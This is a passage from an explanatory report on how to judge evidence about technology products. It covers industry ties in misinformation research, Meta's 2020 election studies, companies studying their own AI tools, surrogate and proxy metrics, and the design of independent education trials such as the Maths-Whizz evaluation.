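The figure doesn't mean that companies shaped half of the research, because a small grant from Google counts even if the article is about X. But the search missed a lot of company funding. When the team compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

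A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support and collaboration, and people with six or more articles in these journals almost always had an industry tie. Editors with ties handled about a third of the articles that had academic editors, and none of those ties appeared in print. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one article in five had no industry-linked author, editor or reviewer. This estimate is less certain than the other figures because they assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

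The team compared topics but not findings, so it is unknown whether the ties changed any results. Ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Companies may steer researchers toward studying user behavior, or they may fund people who already study it.

The team declared its own links, including a 2018 Meta grant on which one member was senior personnel and Microsoft funding for a center that two members belong to. It didn't release its data, because the records would identify individual scientists, so other researchers can't easily check how it classified each tie.

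### The 2020 election studies

The most ambitious attempt to combine a company's access to its own data with the independence of outside researchers began in 2020. Researchers at Meta approached two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, about studying how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Fifteen more academics joined them.

University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that the academics chose the questions and designs, and that Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta couldn't censor findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the text. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stressed that the company hadn't paid them. But the academics relied on Meta for data and for the ability to run experiments,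 as Stars and Stripes (2023) reported, and they saw platform-wide data only as totals.

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In one experiment, the researchers gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent about 21% less time on the platforms than users with the normal feed. On Facebook they saw 43% less uncivil content, but 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Attitudes also didn't change when the researchers removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources, although people who saw no reshares learned less about the news.

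Stroud and Tucker interpreted this cautiously, suggesting that three months might be too short, or that people have too many other sources of information for one feed to matter. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists two more papers from 2024, including one on the experiment in which people left the platforms.

The chronological-feed experiment was later disputed. While it was running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal feed to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper didn't report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate set of Meta's data and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% after the election. The normal feed was the control condition, so the experiment had compared the chronological feed with a version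 of Facebook that showed unusually little news from untrustworthy sources.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The paper reported 41% less untrustworthy content in the normal feed than in the chronological one. Suppose an ordinary Facebook feed contains 100 units of such content, and the emergency changes cut that to 76 for the last 51 days of the 91-day experiment, after the election.

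average in the normal feed during the experiment = (40 × 100 + 51 × 76) / 91 ≈ 87

amount in the chronological feed = 87 / 0.59 ≈ 147

An ordinary feed, at 100, has 32% less untrustworthy content than one at 147. On these assumptions, Facebook's algorithm still reduces exposure, but by less than the paper reported. The true correction could be smaller or larger, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and a surge of election rumors may have hidden part of the drop.

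The finding about attitudes is less vulnerable to this problem, though Bagchi and colleagues think some other results could change too. They worry that a company could make such changes to influence a study, but they don't accuse Meta of doing so. The academics had committed to their design in advance, but Meta remained free to change the product, and the public still doesn't know when most of the changes took effect. Even the critics depended on Meta for their data, which the company hadn't updated since 2022.

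The project was still producing papers in July 2026. In the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher there, examines one of these papers, which measured how much of people's feeds came from untrustworthy sources. The median Facebook user's share was 1.1%. When the researchers removed such sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, none of the ten outcomes they tracked changed.

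Rizoiu calls the study good science, but points out that a source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice, so any source they missed counted as trustworthy. The experiment also removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The study is decent evidence that removing about three posts a day for three months does little, but weak evidence about misinformation in general.

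Twelve of the paper's 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and every measurement came through the company's systems. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as an independent evaluator, called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against making it the model. Meta's permission was still valuable because outsiders using browser extensions can't change what people see in phone apps. No one can repeat the latest experiment in the United States because Meta ended its fact-checking program there in April 2025.

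### AI laboratories that study their own products

AI labs have begun to publish evidence on how chatbots affect learning and wellbeing. OpenAI's October 2025 figures on distressed users are the simplest case, because outside clinicians advised the company but didn't control what it published.

The MIT Media Lab had a larger role than OpenAI in a study they published together in March 2025. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and answered standard questionnaires about loneliness and dependence. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers had assigned people to different kinds of conversation but not to different amounts of use, so lonely people may have used it more. OpenAI still deserves credit for publishing the result, since a company selling a chatbot would rather report the opposite.

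*The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a National Education Policy Center essay by the education researcher Ben Williamson, notes that Google is running randomized trials of its Gemini-based tutors in schools in Sierra Leone and the UK. OpenAI has built a "measurement suite" to assess what students learn with Study Mode, a version of ChatGPT for learners.

One of Google's British trials, published in late 2025, tested its AI tutor on Eedi, a mathematics platform. Human tutors supervised the AI and could edit its messages before pupils saw them. Pupils who had the AI's help solved 66% of problems at the start of the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had human tutors alone. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a dashboard. But the trial had only 165 pupils, and Eedi helped to run it and supplied the problems.

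Anthropic published a less flattering result in January 2026. Two of its researchers, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and gave a random half of them an AI assistant. The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. The assistant saved them little time. Anthropic earns much of its money from AI that writes code, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate this finding. The quiz came straight after the task, though, and 52 people is a small sample.

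A company that publishes an unfavorable paper may still be withholding other results. If it ran ten studies and released the three best and one bad one, it would look candid, and outsiders would need a list of all ten to know that six were missing.

### When independent research is worse

Builders have advantages as evaluators. They know where their product tends to fail, they have the full records, and only they can run an experiment inside it. Limbic's null result on symptoms came from a trial with an active control group, which many academic studies of chatbots lack.

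An evaluation can be independent and still be unreliable, as academic research on AI in education shows. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of the 39 meta-analyses that reported benefits and found serious flaws in all of them. Barshay reported that O'Neill described "impossible statistics" and "hallucinated references" and said some errors were visible from the abstracts alone. One underlying study gave nursing students three hours a week with an instructor using AI and compared them with students who had no study sessions. Other studies didn't measure learning. The 14 papers had more than 3,000 citations between them.

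One widely cited meta-analysis combined 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning by 0.867 SD, several times what good trials of educational software usually find. Two researchers at Hangzhou Normal University wrote it, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). The journal retracted it almost a year after publication, following a complaint by two Norwegian scholars.

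Even academics with no product to sell have reasons to prefer positive results. O'Neill found that two thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. The problem is older than AI. In 645 studies of school programs summarized in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), published articles reported effects about twice as large as unpublished documents did.

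*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and colleagues, combines 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. After correction for publication bias, the average effect fell to 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected figure. By that estimate, selective publication distorted the results more than Wolf's developer effect did, although the two studies used different methods. The corrected average is also of little use to a school, because "AI in education" covers so many different things that the effect in any new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.5 and 1.9 SD.

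Williamson worries that unreliable academic work will leave large technology companies as the main trusted source of evidence on AI in education. A school choosing between a sloppy university study and a well-run trial by Google may be right to give Google's more weight. But the school would still have to rely on Google to publish trials with unfavorable results.

Company money can also pay for research that the company doesn't control. *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (National Academies, 2023) records a workshop at which Adrian Hernandez of Duke University argued that disclosure alone isn't enough, but that institutions can manage most conflicts of interest if someone assesses them and enforces a plan. David Michaels, a professor of public health, pointed to the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental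 Protection Agency and the car industry. The two funders have different interests, so neither can count on getting the answer it wants.

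## When can an internal metric stand in for an outcome?

An internal metric can stand in for an outcome if studies that measured both have shown that a product's effect on the metric predicts its effect on the outcome. Such a metric is called a surrogate. Medical researchers have studied surrogates for decades because it can take more than ten years to learn whether a cancer drug helps people live longer. Technology companies now use some of the same methods.

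### What a metric can do without validation

Internal metrics are fast, detailed and available for every user. If an update breaks a program's fractions lessons on one brand of tablet, the number of completed lessons on those tablets will drop within hours, and engineers can look for the fault. An outside test of 500 pupils in June might include only three who use that tablet, too few for anyone to notice the problem.

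Internal metrics can also reveal harm early. A depression app that collects PHQ-9 scores every two weeks can detect users who are getting sharply worse, months before a trial could produce results.

For these purposes, a bad reading only has to be worth investigating, and a false alarm takes someone a few hours to check. A company needs much stronger evidence to claim that a good reading means its users have benefited.

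### The Prentice criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition for this is that once we know someone's surrogate value, learning whether they had the treatment tells us nothing more about their outcome. If Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and W the treatment:

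P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Practice scores in the Turkish chatbot trial fail this condition. Pupils who had the chatbot with teachers' hints did far better in practice than pupils with textbooks, but no better on the exam. A textbook pupil would probably do better on the exam than a chatbot pupil with the same practice score, so to predict exam results we would need to know who had the chatbot as well as the practice scores.

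*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's standard as very high and probably unrealistic. A tutoring program can change exam results in ways its quizzes don't record, for example by making pupils more confident or taking time from other homework. Checking whether a metric meets the standard also requires data on the treatment, the metric and the outcome for the same people, which a company with only its own records doesn't have.

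### Why correlation isn't enough

A product can affect an outcome through the metric and also by other routes:

effect on outcome = b × effect on metric + direct effect

Here b is the change in the outcome that one extra SD of the metric causes. Suppose a meditation app adds a feature that raises minutes of use by 0.3 SD, and each extra SD of minutes improves wellbeing by 0.4 SD. But the feature relies on late-night notifications, which disturb sleep and lower wellbeing by 0.2 SD, however long people meditate.

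0.4 × 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.08 SD

Users end up slightly worse off, even though they meditate more and meditation is good for them. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It happens here because the harm of 0.2 is larger than the 0.12 benefit from the extra minutes. The company's records include the 0.3 but not the lost sleep.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug increased the risk of cardiac death.

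The estimate of b can also be wrong. If the company gets 0.4 by comparing heavy users with light ones, some of that difference probably exists because people with calmer lives have more time to meditate. If the causal effect is 0.1, the extra minutes improve the outcome by 0.03 SD instead of 0.12.

A reversal can happen even when b is right on average and there is no direct effect. Suppose a new feature adds 20 minutes of weekly use for each of 60 users who don't benefit from extra minutes, and removes 10 minutes for each of 40 users who do. Average use rises by (60 × 20 − 40 × 10) / 100 = 8 minutes, but wellbeing falls for the 40 users and stays the same for the other 60.

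*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- People with higher values of the metric have better outcomes, both with the product and without it.
- Whatever level of the metric we pick, at least as large a share of people exceed it with the product as without it.
- Among people with the same value of the metric, those with the product do at least as well as those without it.

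A company that runs A/B tests can check the second condition from its own records, but the other two require outcome data. Recent work, including *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) and *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026), examines how much a new study can differ from past ones before a surrogate is likely to mislead. This helps when the new study measures only the surrogate, but it depends on past studies that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

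In cancer research, a metric can predict outcomes very well for individual patients but hardly at all for treatments. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses 12 trials of drugs given before breast cancer surgery. Patients with no cancer left in the removed tissue later had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events of other patients. But the drugs that cleared the cancer in more patients didn't reliably prevent more of these events. Differences in how well the drugs cleared tumors explained only about 3% of the variation in their longer-term effects (R² = 0.03).

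Another surrogate, survival without relapse, did much better. In trials of one type of drug for early breast cancer, effects on it explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Using it could cut the wait for a trial's results from about 13 years to 6.

If a tutoring company shows that pupils who master more skills get better exam results, it has checked the link only among individual pupils. To use mastery in place of exam results, it also needs several trials showing that versions of the program that raise mastery more also raise exam results more.

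Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason for such failures is that people respond to the surrogate. Doctors may treat patients more aggressively if some cancer remains, which narrows the later gap between a good drug and a poor one. Similarly, teachers using a dashboard might give extra lessons to the classes with the lowest mastery figures, so two programs with very different figures could end the year with the same exam results.

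### The surrogate index

One metric usually captures only part of what a program does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. They first use older data, in which people's early measures and final outcomes are both known, to learn how one predicts the other:

index = E[Y | S, X]

The index is the average outcome among people with early measures S and background characteristics X. Researchers calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment, then subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's.

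If the relationship is linear, the calculation is easy. Suppose that in past data each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing high school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. A program that raises mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2 is then predicted to raise the chance of finishing high school by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

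The prediction is right if three assumptions hold. First, assignment to the program must be random or equivalent to random. Second, the early measures must together satisfy the Prentice criterion. Third, the link between early measures and outcomes must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

In their example, past ads were informative, so people who clicked were often interested in the product, and clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait ad also draws clicks from people who aren't interested, so its clicks would overpredict purchases. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error, because people who clicked by mistake leave quickly.

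Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training program from the late 1980s. A randomized trial in Riverside offered the program to 4,405 welfare recipients and withheld it from 1,040 others. The program raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set that result aside and tried to predict it from early records of work, earnings and benefits. They built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

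| Early data used | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 6 months | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After 18 months, the index was very close to the nine-year result. The average effect measured up to that point was almost twice as large, because the early gains later faded. But after six months the index had shown only half the true effect, and a researcher at the time wouldn't have known how long to wait.

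Athey and colleagues could also check two of the assumptions, because they had the full nine years of data. At 18 months, the Prentice criterion held well. Among Riverside residents with similar early records, those in the program did only 0.4 points better over the nine years, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed, since people in Riverside did 1.1 points worse than people elsewhere with similar records. If that shortfall was the same with and without the program, it cancels out when we subtract one group's results from the other's, which may be why the index was still accurate.

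Without the Prentice assumption, the same 18 months of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The index's narrow margin of error comes mainly from its assumptions, so a company should quote that margin only if it has evidence for them.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success, in which an index accurately predicted the effect after one month, as researchers confirmed once they had 18 months of revenue data. Media companies have a harder problem because people with a lot of free time use an app more both this week and next year, so free time explains part of the link between short-term and long-term use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring this leads to overestimates of long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) attempts to correct for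 such hidden causes.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Large technology companies run thousands of A/B tests a year, so they can look for metrics that predicted the long-term result in earlier tests. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 tests of a recommender system. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

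quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation, across tests, between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the outcome. The noise is the variance of the measurement error in a test, and the signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between tests. More users mean less noise, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. The figures in this example are invented:

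| Proxy | r | Noise / signal | Quality | Quality with ten times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Clicks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Clicks are the better guide in the small test, even though they are less closely related to the outcome, but return visits are much better in the large one. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends this idea by combining the proxy with the long-term outcome itself, using weights that depend on the proxy's quality and the size of the test.

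It is easy to overestimate r. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its clicks and its long-term use will look high, even if the change being tested did nothing. In a simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects had a correlation of 0.2 and the errors had one of 0.7. Since the errors had twice the variance of the true effects, the raw results had a correlation of

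(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 ≈ 0.53

A company can detect this problem by randomly splitting users into groups that all get the same product. Any correlation between the groups' apparent effects must then come from chance differences between users.

After correcting for this, Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three metrics into one proxy and tested it on experiments they hadn't used to build it. Its quality was 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. Under their assumptions, a proxy with a quality of 0.30 points in the right direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 60% figure covers every test, including those with tiny effects. The proxy should do better on clear results, which are normally the only ones a company would act on, but 0.30 is still low for a carefully built proxy at a company with hundreds of experiments to learn from.

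*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports more encouraging results from Netflix, where launch decisions based on an early index agreed with decisions based on two-month results about 95% of the time. Of the changes the index favored, 79% also passed at two months, and the index favored 65% of all the changes that passed. The index is useful, but the 95% overstates how useful. These figures imply that only about one test in ten passed, so never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month decisions about 90% of the time.

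*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 participants from 15 platforms and four universities. Most agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the same metric that the company cares about later. Similarly, a school that wants to know how well pupils will read in June could give them an outside reading test in January.

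The exceptions they list often involve the quality of what users see:

- YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.
- Facebook switched off some of its protections against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, and after two years they were less active.
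- Facebook sent people fewer, more relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but had risen after a year.

A company that trusted the early figures would have made the wrong choice each time, even by its own standards.

The long-term outcome in this research is usually another internal metric, such as revenue or the number of daily users after six months. A proxy that predicts it well can be used to forecast the company's business. To learn how the product affects users, a company would have to apply the same methods to an independent outcome, such as sleep or exam results, and measure it in many experiments. That would be expensive but statistically possible.

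### How Google corrected its advertising figures

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google used long experiments to correct a short-run metric. Showing more ads can bring in more money in a short test, but people who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore them. If extra ads raise clicks by 5% at first, and users then become 8% less willing to click, clicks end up about 3% below where they started (1.05 × 0.92 ≈ 0.97).

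To separate this learning from the immediate effect of having more ads on the page, Google showed one group more ads for several months and another group the usual number, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from habits people had formed earlier.

That method gives an answer only at the end, so each day the team also drew a new group from users who normally saw the usual ads. Each day's group saw the same ads as the long-term group but didn't have months of experience with them. The team compared the two groups to track the habit as it formed.

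Each study took about three months, so even Google had few of them. The team used the results to build a simple model that predicts the long-run change from short-term measures. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked drove the change. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and says this was good for both users and the business.

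The model worked for changes to the number and ranking of ads, but the team found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict. Ad clicks are also an outcome that matters more to Google than to its users. Other companies can still use the method of running a few slow experiments to correct the metric that people use every day.

### Why validation expires

A surrogate can stop working even if the original research was sound. Across ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatments' effects on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival. Buyse and colleagues report that the figure was 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. By then, doctors had more treatments to offer after the disease worsened, so the time before that point mattered less to how long patients lived.

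Adaptive systems change much faster than cancer care. A tutoring company may replace its language model twice in one school year, and a recommender that retrains on new data changes even if no engineer modifies it. A study of last year's version is therefore evidence about a somewhat different product. Workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate works only for experiments of the same kind, so a surrogate built from notification tests could be very misleading about a new ranking.

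The users change too. Early customers of a health app may be keen volunteers, while later ones may get it through an employer and rarely open it. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that even a difference in timing can change the trends an index relies on. Short tests also include too many heavy users, because people who don't open the app during the test never enter it.

Optimizing for a metric also makes it a weaker stand-in for the outcome, as Goodhart's law predicts. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60.

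Companies also usually stop a test early if the results look bad, so their long experiments provide less evidence about harmful changes than about good ones. A surrogate may therefore be least reliable for harmful changes, where a mistake would hurt users most.

### Recalibrating the figure

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate index without some long-run experiments. The same reasoning suggests that, for any internal metric, someone should regularly measure the real outcome in a random sample of users and use the result to correct the company's figure for everyone.

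Suppose a tutoring program has 20,000 pupils and its dashboard says that they have mastered 80% of the skills they were assigned. An outside tester draws 400 pupils by lottery from everyone who was offered the program, including those who stopped using it, and tests each of them on a random selection of those skills. The dashboard gives these 400 pupils an average of 82%, but they pass only 70% of the outside questions. The dashboard is therefore about 12 points too high:

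corrected figure = 80 + (70 − 82) = 68%

If the gap between dashboard and test has a standard deviation of 40 points from pupil to pupil, the margin of error is about 4 points either way (2 × 40 / √400). Adding the dashboard to the test makes the estimate more precise if the dashboard contains real information about each pupil. Otherwise, the tester may as well ignore it and report the 70%.

Repeating the exercise shows whether the correction still holds:

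| | Dashboard, all pupils | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | 80% | 68% |
| Winter | 86% | 69% |
| Spring | 91% | 67% |

The dashboard has risen by 11 points while pupils' knowledge has barely changed. Subtracting the 12-point gap measured in the fall would give 79% for spring, which is still 12 points too high. With samples of this size, a change in the gap of less than about 6 points could be due to chance.

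To find the program's effect, the tester also needs a control group chosen by lottery. If those pupils answer 60% of the same questions correctly, the effect is about 8 points. After repeating the test with several versions of the software, the company can also check whether the versions that raised the dashboard figure most had the largest effects on the outside test. Cancer researchers make the same kind of comparison across trials.

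An extra round of outside testing makes sense after a major update, when the product reaches a new kind of user, or when the company starts paying bonuses based on the internal metric. Each round should use new questions that the builder hasn't seen, or the outside test will become another target.

The sample also has to stay random. If only 150 of the 400 pupils turn up, and they are mostly those who like the program, the correction will be too small. It is usually better to select 200 pupils and follow up with any who miss the test than to invite 2,000 and accept whoever replies.

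## How can outcomes be measured independently of the builder?

To measure an outcome independently, someone other than the builder has to choose the test, decide by lottery who gets the product, keep the data and publish the result. England has many such trials because the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity founded in 2011, pays outside evaluators to test school programs.

A trial of Maths-Whizz, an AI tutor for children aged 5 to 13, was published in June 2026. Whizz Education, the company behind the tutor, had already studied its own records from the trial. In *A Year of Learning*, it reported that 63% of the pupils who used the program as much as recommended had made "up to 16 weeks" of extra progress. That phrase could describe a pupil who gained one week. The company warned that its figures were preliminary.

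The independent evaluation found a smaller effect, with pupils offered the program making one extra month's progress on average (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of Whizz Education*). EEF's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme* reports an effect of 0.08 SD for all pupils and 0.14 SD for those eligible for free school meals, who come from poorer families. An earlier study in Mexico, which didn't assign pupils by lottery, reported that the program produced three months' progress after only seven weeks.

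Suppose several school districts want to know whether an AI mathematics tutor would help their pupils. They could copy much of the Maths-Whizz trial, but they should change its comparison group and add a later test.

### What to agree before the trial

The districts, or a foundation acting for them, should choose and pay the evaluator. If the company did, an evaluator hoping for more work would have a reason to please it. Under EEF's *Evaluators Guide* (2025), evaluators compete for each contract and EEF appoints one. The company helps plan the trial and can comment on the draft report, but the evaluator leads the design and writes the report.

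Companies usually recruit the schools, as Whizz Education did for the Maths-Whizz trial. This doesn't bias the comparison if random assignment comes afterwards, but the schools that join may be unusually willing. Schools in the Maths-Whizz trial needed enough tablets or laptops and had to contribute £500.

Next, the evaluator preregisters the trial, including the rules for excluding pupils, so that nobody can choose the most flattering outcome or group of pupils later. If a trial of a useless product measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. EEF requires evaluators to register their trials and to get its agreement before changing the design. It also keeps every version of the plan on its website, so readers can see what changed.

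The contract should also require publication by a fixed date, whatever the result, so that the company can't hide a disappointing trial. Accelerate got companies to accept similar terms for its evaluations. Nevill writes in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* that EEF publishes all its findings and had published reports even on the two trials, out of 150, that it had stopped early.

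### Which classes get the tutor

All pupils take a test before the evaluator draws lots to decide which classes get the tutor, so the result of the draw can't affect anyone's effort on the test. The lottery prevents keen teachers or stronger classes from ending up mostly in one group.

Assigning whole classes also reduces spillover. If half of a class had the tutor, the other pupils could look at their neighbors' screens, and the teacher might change the lesson for everyone. If pupils without the tutor still got a quarter of its benefit, a true effect of 0.08 SD would be measured as 0.06 SD.

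Many schools don't want to join a trial and get nothing. *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, the trial plan by Sahasranaman, Aston and colleagues, avoids this by giving the program to two of the four year groups in every school. A lottery decided whether a school's Years 2 and 4 or its Years 3 and 5 would use it. The evaluators could then compare Year 2 pupils who had the program with Year 2 pupils in other schools who didn't.

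The districts' trial should give the comparison classes other mathematics work for the same amount of time. Maths-Whizz was meant to add 45 to 60 minutes a week to normal mathematics lessons, so some of its effect may come from the extra practice. EEF reports that pupils used it for an average of 32 minutes a week, or about 20 hours over a 38-week school year. If 20 hours of worksheets would have raised scores by 0.05 SD, the software itself added only 0.03 SD.

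A school with half an hour to spare might reasonably care about the full 0.08, but one that already uses worksheets in that half hour needs to know about the 0.03. Adding a third group that continued as normal would provide both figures, but it would increase the number of pupils by half.

### The test, the analysis and the data

At the end of the year, pupils work without the tutor on a test that the company didn't write. This prevents the company from matching its lessons to the questions and pupils from scoring well only because they have help. The Maths-Whizz trial used Star Maths, a test from another company, Renaissance. It gives each child 24 questions from a bank of 2,000 and adjusts their difficulty as the child answers. The administrators who supervised the test didn't know which year groups had used the program, so they couldn't favor either group.

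The main analysis is intention-to-treat, because otherwise the result would describe only the most motivated users. Sahasranaman and colleagues also planned a secondary analysis that accounted for usage, but they defined sufficient use by class. A class qualified if its pupils averaged at least 30 minutes or three lessons a week, so a pupil who did nothing still counted toward the class's result.

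The report should give raw scores as well as an effect size. A gain of 2 points is 0.1 standard deviations (SD) if the scores have an SD of 20 points, but 0.2 SD in a selective school where the SD is 10. Simpson argues in *On the misinterpretation of effect size* that an effect size measures how clearly a whole experiment separates two groups and shouldn't be used to rank programs. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* that reading one more word per minute counted as anything from 0.03 to 0.55 SD across reading studies from low- and middle-income countries.

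A second test several months later would show whether the gain lasted. The Maths-Whizz evaluators planned no follow-up. The cheapest follow-up is often the next state exam, which pupils take anyway, but the comparison classes would have to go without the tutor until then.

Finally, a third party should hold the data, so that the company can't alter or withhold them and other researchers can check the analysis. In EEF trials, the evaluator controls the test data and then transfers them to an archive run by a separate organization, FFT Education. Nevill says Durham University reanalyzes all the headline results.

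Records of use are harder to make independent. In the Maths-Whizz trial, they came from the company's own platform, according to the trial registration from the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), which ran the evaluation. Whizz Education says that pupils in the trial logged 475,000 hours of active learning. About half of the 10,369 pupils had access, so each would have averaged around 92 hours, more than four times the 20 hours implied by EEF's figure. The two figures may cover different activities, or the larger one may include time when the program was open but nobody was working. An evaluator could settle this with the raw logs, so the contract should guarantee access to them.

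### How many pupils a trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, which they call 80% power. At the usual 5% significance level, if d is the effect in standard deviations, a trial needs

pupils per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

A study needs 392 pupils in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 SD and about 4,360 to detect one of 0.06 SD, because halving the effect quadruples the number of pupils required.

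Assigning whole classes raises these numbers, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar scores. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.15 and each class has 25 pupils, the number of pupils has to rise by a factor of

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

| Effect to detect | Pupils per group, assigned individually | Pupils per group, assigned by class | Classes per group |
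|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 392 | about 1,800 | about 72 |
| 0.06 SD | about 4,360 | about 20,000 | about 800 |

If the initial test explains half of the variation in final scores, both between classes and within them, the trial needs only half as many classes. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD would then take about 400 classes per group, or 20,000 pupils in total. The median EEF trial has had 2,222 pupils, and the average cost is around £500,000. A trial nine times as large would probably cost millions, though less than nine times as much, because designing and analyzing it takes about the same work.

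Sahasranaman and colleagues designed the Maths-Whizz trial to detect an effect of 0.11 SD, with about 8,700 pupils in 58 schools. If the finished trial was about as precise as planned, the 0.08 SD result has a margin of error of roughly 0.08 either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.16 SD. In *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring*, EEF expresses confidence that the program caused the extra progress. EEF recommends about 10% of the programs it evaluates, including Maths-Whizz. Because it selects them partly on their results, some probably did well partly by chance, so a repeat trial of Maths-Whizz would be useful.

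Eedi, the mathematics platform that tested Google's tutor on 165 pupils, planned a larger trial of AI tutoring for spring 2026. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) describes a design with 1,200 pupils and Star Maths as the main outcome. The company runs the trial itself, but it chose an outside test and registered it publicly. The trial assigns pupils individually, which gives more precise estimates than assigning whole classes but allows spillover between classmates.

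The main comparison is between two AI tutors, one of which also gets information about the pupil's past work. Eedi Labs calculated that the trial has a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them if one exists, so a null result wouldn't show that the extra information is useless.

### What independent trials have found

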